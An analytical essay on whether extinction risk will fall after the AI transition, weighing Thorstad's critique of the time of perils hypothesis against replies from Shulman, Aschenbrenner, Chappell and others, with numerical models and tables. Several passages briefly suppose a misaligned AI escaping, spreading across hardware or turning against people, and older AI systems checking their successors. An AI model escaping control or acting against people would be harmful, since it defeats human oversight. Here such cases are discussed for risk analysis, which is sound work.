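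A long time of perils also changes which programmes are worth most. The values in Thorstad's table are for a programme that affects only this century. With ten perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 26.9*v*. Making the same cut in all ten centuries would raise the chance of reaching safety from 10.7% to 13.7% and be worth about 300*v*. Ending the perils one century sooner would be worth about 270*v*, the same as removing all of this century's risk, because both leave humanity with nine dangerous centuries to survive instead of ten. With fifty perilous centuries, however, even making the 20% to 18% cut in all fifty would be worth only 0.9*v*.

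### Gradual declines and later dangers

Risk might decline slowly, or fall and then rise again, although assuming a sudden drop at the end of a fixed period makes the algebra easier. Muñoz Morán's 2023 year-by-year model for Rethink Priorities can represent any of these paths, and it lets a programme's effect last for any number of years.

In his worked example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year afterwards, or about 1% per century. A programme halves the risk for the first five years. Without it, the future is worth 5,117 years of the world as it is now. The programme raises humanity's chance of surviving those five years by about 0.56 percentage points, which increases the value of the future by 28.6 years.

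That is 229 billion life-years at today's population, or roughly 130 times what living people gain. The example also assumes that the universe ends after 10,000 years. At a risk of 0.01% a year, humanity would have more than a one-in-three chance of surviving the 9,900 years after the perils, so this cut-off matters more than Muñoz Morán suggests. Without it, the programme would be worth about 45 years, or about 200 times what living people gain.

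Muñoz Morán then compares four paths, in which risk stays constant, falls after one time of perils, falls after each of two "great filters" (periods of unusually high risk), or declines exponentially. For each path, he calculates the value of a programme that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for as long as its effect lasts. He measures value in years of the present world. The table shows his results for a world whose yearly value stays constant, converted to millions of life-years at 8 billion life-years per year.

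| Path of risk | Effect lasts 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 | 38 | 242 | 354 |
| One time of perils | 71 | 707 | 1,660 | 2,500 |
| Two great filters | 58 | 580 | 1,360 | 3,060 |
| Exponential decline | 4.2 | 40 | 255 | 388 |

For an effect that lasts five years, a time of perils makes the programme about 18 times as valuable as it is under constant risk, and raises the gap ratio from about 12 to about 200. This increase is small compared with the thousands in the lower rows of Thorstad's table, seemingly because post-peril risk, as the results imply, is again about 1% per century. The top row of the table gives the same answer.

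A second great filter lowers the value of short-lived programmes by only 18%. If humanity has about an 80% chance of surviving one more dangerous period, the future beyond it keeps about 80% of its expected value. For the same reason, the perilous centuries in Thorstad's formula need not be consecutive. Two dangerous centuries separated by a thousand safe years reduce the future's value about as much as two in a row, provided the post-peril future is much longer than the interval. An endless series of filters would ruin the future, because it would amount to a constant risk with pauses.

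If the effect lasts 2,000 years, the second filter makes the programme more valuable, because the programme reduces the risk in both dangerous periods. Muñoz Morán doubts that many programmes would have effects lasting anywhere near that long, and suggests 50 years as a likely upper limit. With a single time of perils, extending the effect from 5 years to 50 multiplies the programme's value by ten, but extending it from 50 to 500 only slightly more than doubles it, because the dangerous period lasts only a century.

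The exponential decline is barely better than constant risk. Muñoz Morán writes the risk in year *t* as

*r*(*t*) = *r*₀e^(−λ*t*) + *r*∞,

where *r*₀ is the part of the risk that disappears over time, λ is the speed at which it does so, and *r*∞ is the part that remains. The decline in his scenario is evidently so slow that humanity will probably be extinct before it has got far.

A faster decline would give a very different result. Suppose the risk starts at a rate equivalent to 20% per century and declines towards 0.01%.

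| Time for the excess risk to halve | Chance of surviving the decline | Gap ratio for a cut made now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 72% | 18,000 |
| 1,000 years | 4% | 1,000 |
| 5,000 years | 1 in 10 million | 12 |

A steady improvement in safety can therefore do nearly as much as a sudden one if the risk halves every century or so. A decline over many thousands of years is too slow to help a civilisation that can expect to last about 450 years.

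The level at which the risk settles also matters. Muñoz Morán proves that if the yearly risk settles at any level above zero, the value of the future is finite under every pattern of growth he considers. If the risk instead fell exponentially toward zero, humanity would have some chance of lasting forever, and the expected value of the future would be infinite unless something else, such as the end of the universe, limited it.

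These results assume that every year is worth the same. If later years are worth more, a fall in risk matters much more, because humanity has to last a long time to benefit from growth. For an effect that lasts five years, replacing constant risk with a time of perils multiplies the programme's value by the following amounts:

| Growth in value | Increase from a time of perils |
|---|---|
| None | 18 times |
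| Rapid growth up to a ceiling | 48 times |
| Linear | 330 times |
| Quadratic | 7,300 times |
| Cubic | 160,000 times |

For a given duration, the highest and lowest values in the model differ by a factor of roughly a hundred million. Muñoz Morán warns against confidence in any single estimate because there is so little data to fit such models to. Even so, a post-peril risk of about 1% per century is low enough to produce astronomical values if the world's value grows cubically, though the same risk leaves the gap ratio near 200 in a world without growth.

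## Would extinction risk fall once the AI transition is past?

Anyone who expects extinction risk to fall to 0.01% per century, or even to 1%, after the AI transition has to explain what would remove the other dangers and keep later AI systems safe. The most ambitious explanation is that AI would do both. Older explanations are that people will become rich enough to buy safety, grow wiser, or spread to other planets.

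### AI as protector

In 2022, Carl Shulman listed seven developments he thought would probably bring extinction risk close to zero within a few centuries. He was replying to the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*, which accepts that humanity might become resilient to natural hazards but calls it unrealistic to expect the total risk to vanish. The first two columns of the table follow the list in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry, and the third adds an objection to each item.

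| Development | Danger it would reduce | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and better technology | Natural disasters | These are already a tiny part of the total |
| Cheap detection of pathogens, barriers and sterilisation | Natural and engineered disease | Attackers may design around the defences |
| Technology that protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | Extinction after a nuclear war | The next war may involve worse weapons |
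| Local production with short supply chains | Collapse after a disruption | Weapons also become easier to make locally |
| Space settlement | Disasters on a single planet | Some dangers can travel |
| Aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI | Later AI takeovers | The protector has to stay aligned, and stay ahead |
| AI systems that enforce treaties and keep policies stable | War with weapons of mass destruction | Rival states have to accept the policing |

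Some of these defences would work without being perfect. A disease dies out if each infected person passes it to fewer than one other on average. If each person with a new pathogen would normally infect five others, any mix of detectors, air filters and sterilisation that blocks more than 80% of transmission will end the outbreak. But an attacker could release several pathogens at once. Rethink Priorities points out that nobody can yet tell whether biotechnology will end up favouring attack or defence. If it favours attack, safety would depend on AI systems that stop people from making biological weapons, and that might take more surveillance than people would tolerate.

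Blocking misaligned AI is the item most directly related to the AI transition. A misaligned system that escaped before the transition might find plenty of computers to spread to and no opponent of similar ability. Afterwards, aligned systems could already be running on most of the world's hardware, vastly outnumbering any newcomer. But outnumbering a rogue system would help less against an attack that needs few resources, such as getting a lethal pathogen made.

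Treaties often fail because states can't tell whether their rivals are complying. If every party had helped to build and examine a set of AI inspectors, each might trust the results, and the same inspectors could keep working for centuries. Such an arrangement would be hard to reach, because a state would have to give up a possible military advantage before the inspectors had a track record.

Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a state this secure. Rethink Priorities is more doubtful, because five conditions must all hold. Aligned AI must be able to solve the other risks. It must also defeat misaligned AI, stay aligned indefinitely, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it, and there must be no fatal danger that nobody has thought of. If each condition had an independent 75% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 24%. At 90%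 each, it would be 59%. Treating the conditions as independent probably understates the chance, since an AI able to prevent pandemics and wars would probably also be good at catching misaligned systems.

Thorstad has not really answered the argument. *High risk, low reward* examines wisdom, wealth and space settlement, but sets AI aside in a footnote because the questions it raises are too difficult to cover in one paper. His conclusion that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support therefore doesn't cover the reason many people worried about AI now give for it. When Pierson and Gibert asked him about this in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, he said that nobody had written the argument up in a paper and that the longest version he could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs. He also thinks such forecasts are mostly noise and biases that forecasters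 share, so he prefers not to add his own.

He is right that the argument lacks a full academic defence, but it has been defended more than he acknowledges. Rethink Priorities examined it premise by premise in 2023, drawing on a report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests that a dominant aligned AI could withstand misaligned challengers. And if long-range forecasts are mostly noise, we have as much reason to doubt that risk will stay at 20% as to doubt that it will fall.

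In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a direct reply to Thorstad, Matthew Rendall (2024) argues that superintelligent AI may turn out to be impossible, or that humanity may survive its arrival, and in either case the danger might not recur. A benign AI without rivals could then suppress the other risks permanently. He puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5–10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he said the figure was only his subjective judgement, and that he was more open to a higher one than a lower one.

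### Could one power pull far enough ahead?

Bostrom's version of the argument, from his book *Superintelligence*, relies on a singleton, his term for a single agency that makes the decisions at the global level. It could be an AI or a world government. A singleton would have no rivals to fight or race against, could inspect every laboratory on Earth, and could not leave the burden of safety to others.

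It could also kill everyone. In Bostrom's best-known argument for AI risk, a system improves itself so fast that it takes control before anyone can respond, and then pursues goals that don't include human survival. If an AI that protects people emerged in the same way, it would differ from that system only in its goals.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the assumed speed of AI progress, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they needed enormous increases in labour and capital. If AI research follows the same pattern, powerful systems will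 emerge more slowly, and other projects will have time to compete.

That would make a lone protector less likely, but it would also weaken the case that AI threatens extinction, as Thorstad intends. Someone who accepts his argument should lower their estimates of both the present risk and the chance of such protection.

In an October 2025 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said he still rejects the hypothesis, though he acknowledged that other researchers have built models that support it. His evidence comes from human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. AI researchers could multiply as fast as people could build computers to run them, which might make up for a steep fall in how much each one discovers.

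Copying also leads Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, to expect a single AI to dominate. Unlike a human brain, an AI can be copied, so the owner of a superior one can run it on all the hardware available. Even if developers built several such systems at about the same time, small differences between them would compound as each improved itself, and one would probably soon dominate.

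But copying also helps rivals. Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without repeating the research. So far, the leading developers have been months rather than years ahead. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and coding.

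The value of a four-month lead depends on how AI intelligence grows. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. By the time the leader reaches a thousand times its starting level, a rival four months behind has reached only about six times. If intelligence instead doubled every 7.5 months, the leader would never be more than about 45% ahead. (As Thorstad says of similar claims, it is far from clear what "a thousand times as intelligent" means.) So unless growth becomes explosive, a single protector is more likely to come from an agreement among several powers than from one developer's lead.

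### Wealth and safety

A richer world might choose to be safer even without a protector. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) describes an economy in which some people produce consumption goods and others produce safety. Extinction risk rises with consumption, *C*, and falls with safety output, *H*:

risk = constant × *C*^ε / *H*^β.

The exponents ε and β determine how strongly each kind of output affects the risk. For example, suppose that ε is 1, β is ½, and a tenth of workers produce safety, and that technology then makes everyone four times as productive. The table compares two responses to this change, with each starting level set at 1.

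| | At the start | Same division of workers | Half of workers in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Safety output | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Extinction risk | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Growth doubles the risk if the division of labour stays the same, but if society moves workers into safety, the risk halves and people still consume more than twice as much as before. Aschenbrenner argues that a society that allocates its resources optimally will eventually do this, because as people grow richer, each further purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. Jones's selfish society faces the same trade-off when it decides how much to spend on AI safety.

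Risk would then rise for a time, perhaps centuries, before falling exponentially towards zero. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution. With extinction risk falling this way, humanity would have a real chance of surviving for billions of years. But if consumption raises the risk much faster than safety lowers it, and returns to research diminish too quickly, no policy can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

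Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. His main objection is that consumption drives climate change, but most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from technology. An engineered pathogen is dangerous because somebody knows how to make it, regardless of how much people consume. Technology also raises output in both halves of Aschenbrenner's economy, so proofs about consumption may not apply to technology.

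Safety research can create dangers too. Moving more workers into safety can't by itself stop a large asteroid, because that requires a way of deflecting it. Ord, among others, thinks developing deflection technology would be a mistake, since people would be more likely to use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

*Existential risk and growth* (2024), Aschenbrenner's revision with the economist Philip Trammell, partly answers the main objection. In it, risk rises and then falls with the level of technology. Faster progress can make humanity safer by bringing forward the time when people are rich enough to pay for safety and by shortening the time spent at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a risk of 0.1% a year, getting through it in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the total risk from that stage from about 5% to 2.5%.

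The second reason doesn't apply to transition risks. If an experiment has a 1% chance of killing everyone, doing it ten years sooner leaves that chance at 1%. Moving faster may even increase the total risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a newsletter, quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a yearly risk that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. If it rises with the square of the rate, doing the same experiments twice as fast quadruples the yearly risk and halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles.

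If *g* is the speed of progress, the total risk in this example is *a*/*g* + *bg*, where *a* measures the risk from lingering at dangerous stages and *b* the risk from experiments. The total is lowest when *g* equals √(*a*/*b*). If lingering carries any risk, this speed is above zero, so stopping completely is not the safest choice. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest speed is typically positive and may easily be high.

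Advanced AI could bring the wealth quickly. Growiec and Prettner think it could raise economic growth towards the historical growth rate of computing power, 20–30% a year. At 20% a year, output grows a hundredfold in about 25 years, compared with more than 230 years at 2%. If wealth does reduce extinction risk, AI could shorten the time of perils from centuries to decades.

Thorstad's other objection still applies after the revision. Aschenbrenner's curve depends on the assumption that society spends optimally, and Thorstad gives several reasons why it might not. Each country gains from safety that others pay for, politicians think about the next election, and people are bad at reasoning about rare disasters. The 2024 version argues that faster growth raises the total risk only if policy fails badly enough, or if speed itself adds enough danger. But even if fast growth is safer than slow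 growth, humanity could still have little chance of lasting ten thousand years.

### Growing wiser

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who named the time of perils, blamed the danger on humanity having become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". On this view, risk will fall once humanity is wise enough to handle its power. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede and people to get better at thinking about abstract probabilities and global risks. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who may acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. He thinks humanity as a whole could become more patient even if individuals did not.

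Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why this should happen soon, or how it would cut the risk so far. A country with 5% of the world's people has reason to count only a twentieth of the benefit of preventing extinction, so uniting the world would make the problem at most twenty times as important to whoever governs. He thinks the risk has to fall by a much larger factor than that. A more patient government would also have more reason to prevent extinction, but voters would probably reject one much more patient than they are.

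The comparison with unity isn't quite fair, because importance and risk are different quantities. Suppose a united world produced twenty times as much safety. With the β of ½ from the example above, the risk would fall only by a factor of 4.5. But if each unit of safety halved the remaining risk, going from one unit to twenty would cut it about 500,000-fold. Unity would also remove some dangers directly, since an arms race needs at least two sides. Thorstad has a stronger objection, which is that nobody has shown how humanity would become united or patient. The reforms he mentions include citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations, which are modest steps.

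### Settling other planets

If people lived on several planets, one disaster would be less likely to kill them all. Elon Musk gives this as a main reason for settling Mars, and Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to travel in space. If five planets each faced an independent 20% risk of disaster per century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be only about 0.03%.

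Thorstad replies that the largest risks would not be independent from one planet to another. Settling other planets protects best against natural disasters and might help with climate change, but these make up almost none of the total risk on Ord's figures. If AI and engineered pandemics could reach every settlement, the risk would stay at about 13% per century however many planets people lived on, and the gap ratio would be only about 19.

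Distance would do little to protect settlers on Mars from an AI. Radio signals reach Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, and a system that can take over computers on Earth could presumably attack those on Mars over the same radio link. Settlers could cut the link, but only if they noticed the danger in time. Thorstad also doubts that a few Martian colonists would be much of an obstacle to an AI able to control all life on Earth.

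Disease travels more slowly, because something has to carry it. A voyage of several months would act as a quarantine against most accidental outbreaks. It would be less effective against a group that wanted to kill everyone, since the group could send the pathogen in a sealed container or design one that caused no symptoms for a year.

Settlements around other stars would be safer. The philosopher and astronomer Milan Ćirković notes that, if nothing travels faster than light, people spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe elsewhere. A radio warning would arrive before anything that came by ship, but no sooner than a hostile signal. Thorstad's main objection is that such a spread will take many millennia. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would probably be extinct long before then.

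### Why the danger might last

Thorstad's positive argument against a fall starts from the pessimists' premise that risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Technology will presumably become more powerful still, so by the same reasoning risk should rise. In the podcast with Pierson and Gibert, he adds that the hypothesis requires risk to drop by four or five orders of magnitude and never climb back. Future people could dominate the value of AI safety without a drop that large or that permanent, but his argument that risk should rise still stands. Nielsen (2024) likewise sees AI as one instance of a recurring problem, in which deeper understanding gives people more power to damage the world. His other examples include genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

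AI could speed up such inventions. Suppose each century brings 20 dangerous technologies and each has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity, for a total risk of 2%. If AI speeds up invention tenfold, a century brings 200 of them and the risk rises to 18%. If Bostrom's urn of inventions never runs out, the risk stays at 18% per century. If the urn holds only 200 dangerous technologies, the total risk is 18% at either speed. Faster invention would then end the danger after one century instead of ten, but leave people less time to prepare for each discovery.

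The risk also depends on how many powers have advanced AI. If five states each had a 1% chance per century of starting something that killed everyone, the combined risk would be about 5%. With fifty states or private groups, it would be about 40%. Competition could also raise each one's chance. Growiec and Prettner observe that armies have a strong incentive to remove people from decisions about weapons, because human approval slows their reactions. A few powers might police everyone else and keep the number down, but they would still have to avoid war with one another.

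A society could become more fragile without any attack. Growiec and Prettner describe people voluntarily handing decisions to AI because firms that keep slower human managers lose to firms that don't. They expect the transfer to be irreversible. Extinction might follow much later, when a chance event sets off a danger that had been building unnoticed, or when a misaligned AI gains a new ability. The danger from AI could therefore remain after the transition is past.

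Dependence on AI could also make ordinary disasters deadlier. Suppose there is a 1% chance per century that the AI systems running farms, power grids and hospitals all fail. If people could still do this work themselves, perhaps one such failure in a hundred would lead to extinction, a risk of 0.01% per century. If people had lost the skills and equipment, and half of such failures led to extinction, the risk would be 0.5%. Shulman's local supply chains would reduce this risk if people could run them without the failed AI systems.

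Protective AI has a similar weakness, because it has to stay safe through every replacement. If developers install a new generation each year and each has a 0.1% chance of turning against people and succeeding, the risk is nearly 10% per century. Keeping the risk per century at 0.01% would require a chance of about one in a million for each generation, and confirming a figure that low by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure. If older systems checked their successors and caught 99 out of every 100 bad ones, a rate of one bad successor in 10,000 would be low enough. The older systems might miss more if they shared a flaw with the new ones.

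A protector could avoid the problem by running exact copies of one tested system and never upgrading, but only if it had no rivals to keep up with. This is another reason why the single-power argument matters.

Such stability would also preserve mistakes. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that values, institutions and distributions of power may become locked in, and that people can therefore substantially influence the long-term future in ways other than preventing existential catastrophe. A permanent regime might keep extinction risk at 0.01% and still give people much worse lives than they could have had. Each century would then be worth less than *v*, so a low risk would not restore all of the longtermist value.

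### What evidence would favour each side?

For a long time, humanity's survival will provide little evidence of how high extinction risk is. If the risk is 0.01% per century, humanity has a 99.99% chance of surviving the next hundred years, and if it is 1%, the chance is 99%, so surviving the century would not show which estimate is right.

Near-disasters would be more informative. Suppose that one in every hundred events serious enough to threaten everyone ends in extinction. A risk of 20% per century then implies about 22 such events per century, a risk of 1% implies one, and a risk of 0.01% implies one every ten thousand years. Two or three near-disasters in the decades after the transition would make 0.01% very hard to believe. A few decades without any would be evidence against 20% but could not distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

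If AI systems take over AI research and the leader's advantage grows from months to years, a lone protector becomes more plausible. If rivals keep catching up within months, hope for a fall in extinction risk depends more on treaties, and the sign to look for is competing states letting one another inspect their data centres and weapons. The wealth argument depends on safety spending rising faster than income. If the share of income spent on safety stayed flat through a decade of rapid growth, that would suggest that societies do not follow Aschenbrenner's optimal path.

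Biological defence is easier to test than most items on the list. Public health agencies could measure how quickly their detectors find a harmless test organism, and how far filters and sterilisation cut its spread. For AI, researchers could track how often each new generation fails its safety tests and how many of those failures the older systems catch. A failure rate that dropped steadily while capabilities rose would support Shulman. If each generation brought new kinds of failure that existing checks missed, the danger from AI would look more like a state risk than a transition risk.

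## What follows if we do not know whether risk will fall?

Evidence about long-run extinction risk will take centuries to collect, but governments and donors have to choose now. The gap ratio is 12.5 if risk stays at 20% per century and 25,000 if it drops to 0.01% after this century. People who don't know which will happen can weight each case by how likely they think it is. Even a 1% chance of the drop raises the expected ratio to about 260.

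### Averaging the two cases

Let *p* be someone's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that a time of perils will end with this century. If it does, the later risk is *q* per century, and an absolute cut of *d* in this century's risk is worth *dv*/*q*. If it doesn't, the later risk stays at *r* and the cut is worth *dv*/*r*. Living people gain about 0.4*dv* either way, because most of them will have died before the two cases diverge. Dividing the average longtermist value by that amount gives

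expected gap ratio = 2.5 × [(1 − *p*)/*r* + *p*/*q*].

With *r* at 20%, *q* at 0.01% and *p* at 1%, the bracket is 4.95 + 100, and the ratio is 262. About 95% of the ratio comes from the case where risk is *q*, which has a 1% chance of being true. The table keeps *r* at 20% and varies *q* and *p*.

| Credence that risk falls | Falls to 1% per century | Falls to 0.01% | Falls to one in a million |
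|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 130 | 12,500 | 1.25 million |
| 10% | 36 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 1% | 15 | 260 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 12.7 | 37 | 2,500 |
| One in a million | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| One in a billion | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The two cases contribute equally when *p* is about *q*/*r*. For a fall to 0.01%, that is a credence of one in 2,000, which gives a ratio of 25. So the two valuations stay close in expectation only for someone more than 99.95% sure that risk won't fall that far. A fall to 1% has a much smaller effect. The break-even credence is about one in 20, and even a 10% credence gives a ratio of only 36.

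Because the value of the future depends on 1/*r*, the right average of the risks is the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). At a credence of 1%, the harmonic mean of the later risk is 0.95%. The ordinary average is 19.8%, about twenty times as high, and using it would give a ratio of 12.6.

The formula assumes that any fall in risk comes right after this century and that the programme works equally well whether or not risk falls. If the perils lasted ten centuries, a 10% credence would give a ratio of about 350 and a 1% credence about 46. The programme might also be less effective in a world that was going to become safe, since such a world may already be careful. If the programme were only a tenth as effective there, the ratio at a 1% credence would drop from 262 to 38.

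### The parallel with uncertain discount rates

Economists encountered the same mathematics when they asked how much to spend now to reduce harms centuries away, such as those of climate change. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, assumes that the interest rate in the distant future is unknown. Each possible rate implies a discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar at some later date. Weitzman averages these factors, weighted by probability, and finds the single rate that would produce this average. That rate is a weighted average of the possible rates, with weights that change over time. The discount factors for higher rates shrink faster, so those rates lose weight and the average approaches the lowest possible rate.

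A constant extinction risk works like a discount rate, with the chance of survival as the discount factor. The next table assumes a 99% credence that later risk is 20% and a 1% credence that it is 0.01%.

| Centuries after this one | Survival chance if risk is 20% | Survival chance if risk is 0.01% | Average survival chance | Implied risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 99.9% | 11.6% | 18.3% |
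| 20 | 1.2% | 99.8% | 2.1% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

For the first thousand years the low-risk case hardly matters. After five thousand years, nearly all the remaining chance of survival comes from it.

Weitzman's result was disputed when applied to discount rates, because another seemingly reasonable way of averaging gave the opposite answer. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, concluded that the conflict disappears when people plan their consumption optimally, and that the long-run rate does decline towards its lowest possible value. The same problem does not arise for extinction, because a survival chance is already a probability, and averaging over the cases is the ordinary way to calculate it.

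The argument does not require believing that risk will suddenly drop. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes an animal that stores food without knowing how likely it is to lose the food. If the animal weights each possible rate of loss by its probability, the value of the store falls roughly hyperbolically with time, much more slowly than under exponential decay. Similarly, suppose the annual extinction risk is constant but unknown, with an exponential distribution whose average is equivalent to 20% per century. The chance of surviving *t* centuries is then 1/(1 + 0.223*t*), or 4.3% for a hundred centuries.

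This distribution gives only about one chance in 2,200 to a risk below 0.01% per century. Even so, over a billion years humanity could expect to last about 66 centuries, compared with 4.5 if the risk were known to be 20%. The gap ratio rises from 11.7 to about 170. (*Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) proves a related result: someone who discounts hyperbolically, but is unsure how steeply, should use the harmonic mean of the possible rates for the far future.)

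### The replies to Thorstad

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), the philosopher Chappell uses this reasoning against Thorstad. If one model of the future deserves 99% credence and makes the stakes low, and another deserves 1% and makes them extremely high, the expected stakes are high unless an equally large bad possibility cancels the good one. In his 2022 abstract, Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concludes that pessimism about risk may tell against the overwhelming importance of reducing it. Chappell replies that the hypothesis would have to be vanishingly unlikely, not just probably false, for pessimism to have this effect.

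He borrows the point, made by Ord and two colleagues in 2010, that a tiny probability derived from an argument can be much smaller than the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose a critic is 99% sure of an argument that risk will stay high, and thinks risk has a 10% chance of falling to 0.01% if the argument is wrong. The critic's credence in such a fall is then at least 0.1%, which gives a ratio of 37 or more.

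The averaging argument is mathematically correct, but Chappell's 1% credence is sufficient only if the stakes in the favourable case are high enough. If risk falls to 1% per century and there is no growth, a 1% credence in that case barely changes the ratio.

Rendall's "broader critique", *Extinction risk and longtermism*, starts from estimates of extinction risk that economists have used. The Stern Review of climate change put the risk at 0.1% a year, which implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Yew-Kwang Ng thought this annual rate was at least ten times too high. Rendall says that if the two estimates are equally credible, the effective rate is much closer to Ng's.

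He is right about the direction. Humanity could expect to last 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 at Ng's, so the average is 5,500 years, the same as with a known risk of 0.018% a year. But this raises the gap ratio only from about 26 to 140. Rendall's 5–10% credence in lasting safety raises it far more, to between 1,300 and 2,500 with a risk of 0.01% a year. To support that credence, Rendall quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability that humanity will survive a billion years.

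In December 2025, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a bolder version of the argument. He takes Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives (10⁵⁴ life-years of minds running on computers) and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. That leaves 10⁴⁸ expected lives, so a cut in risk of one part in 10²⁰ is worth 10²⁸ lives. If Thorstad's corrections make the cut a hundred times less valuable, it is still worth 10²⁶. He adds that a one-in-a-trillion chance of some far larger population would raise the expected number further.

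### Thorstad's answer

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that both writers assign a nontrivial probability to the claims he disputes without giving much new evidence for them. Anyone can name scenarios with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. Many such scenarios exclude one another, so most must have very low probabilities. He thinks a strong claim about the distant future should also start with a low probability.

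He breaks the strong form of the time of perils hypothesis into four claims: risk is now very high, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low for a million or a billion years without exception. He doesn't think it's obvious that all four together deserve a probability near 1%, but he doesn't commit to a much lower figure, such as one in 100,000, either.

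Chappell replied in the comments that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He added that the carols are far less credible than a fall in risk, and that Thorstad's earlier paper had called the case for a fall "inconclusive" rather than negligible. Another commenter said he would probably side with Chappell against any credence in a fall below about one in 10,000. That threshold is sensible, because with a fall to 0.01%, a credence of one in 10,000 gives a ratio of only 15.

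So the disagreement is about how low the credence should be. Thorstad's four claims make the hypothesis look less likely than it needs to be. The pessimist already accepts that risk is high now, so that claim does not make the hypothesis any less likely to them, and the other three can be weakened. If risk fell only to 0.1%, a 10% credence would give a ratio of 260. If it fell to 0.01% but returned to 20% after 100,000 years, a 10% credence would give 250. Someone who cannot believe that risk would stay low for a million years may still think one of these less extreme outcomes fairly likely.

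His point about rival scenarios also counts against his own model, since risk staying near 20% for as long as humanity lasts is only one of many possibilities.

A commenter on Chappell's post raised a different objection. He said that giving a very long future a 10% chance means treating extinction in, say, the hundredth century as almost impossible, which also sounds overconfident. He withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk only has to fall in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. If the risk in century *N* is 1/(*N* + 4), for example, it is 20% now, about 1% in the hundredth century and 0.1% in the thousandth, and none of these figures is extreme. The chance of surviving *N* centuries is then 4/(*N* + 4), almost the same curve as for an unknown constant risk.

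The commenter concluded that the expected future is infinite, which is true if there is no limit on time. But the total grows very slowly, and over a billion years the gap ratio reaches only about 180. On this curve, a future ten times as long is about ten times less likely. If it were a hundred times less likely, the ratio would stay below 30. For the ratio to reach the thousands, our credence in a longer future must fall more slowly than its length grows. That would require a positive reason to expect lasting safety, such as the protective AI that Shulman describes.

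### Ten per cent and one in a billion

The large ratios can come from an ordinary credence in a long future or from a tiny credence in an extremely large one. A 10% credence in a risk of 0.01% gives a ratio of 2,500, even if the population never grows. A one-in-a-billion credence in the same future adds only 0.000025 to the ratio. At that credence, even Bostrom's future, in which a population of a billion lasts a billion years, would add only 0.003. To match the constant-risk case, a one-in-a-billion chance needs a future worth at least five billion century-values, which would require settled galaxies or vast numbers of digital minds.

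Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine what to do. Tarsney's (2020) model of space settlement, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, raises this problem. He asks what minimum credence a reasonable person should give to favourable values of each unknown, rather than guessing a single value for each. He suggests at least 0.1% for eventual settlement of the stars and, if that happens, at least 0.1% for a risk no higher than one in a million a year. Those credences alone make $1 million spent on survival about 160 times as valuable as the same money given to people in extreme poverty. Adding small credences in very fast travel and huge digital populations raises that ratio to more than ten billion.

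But Tarsney is uneasy about how this result arises. On his deliberately low estimate, the $1 million has only a 2-in-100-trillion chance of making any difference to humanity's survival, and most of the value may depend on several further unlikely assumptions.

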